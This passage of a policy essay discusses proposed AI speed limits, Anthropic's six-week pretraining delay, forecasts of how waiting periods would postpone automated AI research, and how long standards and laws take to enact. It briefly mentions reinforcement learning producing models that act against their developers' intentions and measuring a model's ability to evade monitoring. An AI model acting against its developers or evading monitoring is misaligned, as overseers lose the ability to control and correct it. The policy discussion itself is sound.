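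Kaplan also argued that a lab could very easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants more attention to how much of the work of building new models is done by AI. These additions would make the limit harder to evade, but they would also give the labs more to negotiate before they could agree on a number.

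On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The time was mainly for improving the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and called it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

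The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low, but the effect is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues. A six-week delay may be a real sacrifice for a company in a close race and still make very little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive.

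A waiting period would do more to shorten the lag. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation that includes speed limits and suggests a period of 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to build better ones. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day period. The project estimates how long each version would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

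| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These estimates are medians with wide ranges, and they depend on the project's own model of how fast AI speeds up AI research. The largest gain, five months, is less than a fifth of ISO's 28 months and about an eighth of the 41 months that the first European AI standard took. Two to three days is about 0.3% of the ISO figure. The waiting period is better suited to quicker remedies, since five months is more than half the time the EU's code of practice took to write.

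Slowing down AI would postpone medical and scientific benefits, and a country that slows alone may lose its lead. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If the United States gave up that whole lead by slowing down, it would gain less than half the time ISO needs for one standard. Lifland infers that a sufficient slowdown would take many years and require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the offer of an agreement is serious. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

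A binding speed limit is also a rule, so it would take time to enact. The Take It Down Act met almost no opposition, yet took 11 months to go from its first introduction in June 2024 to the president's signature. A waiting period introduced in January 2027 and passed as quickly would become law that December, 11 months later than the start date in the project's estimates.
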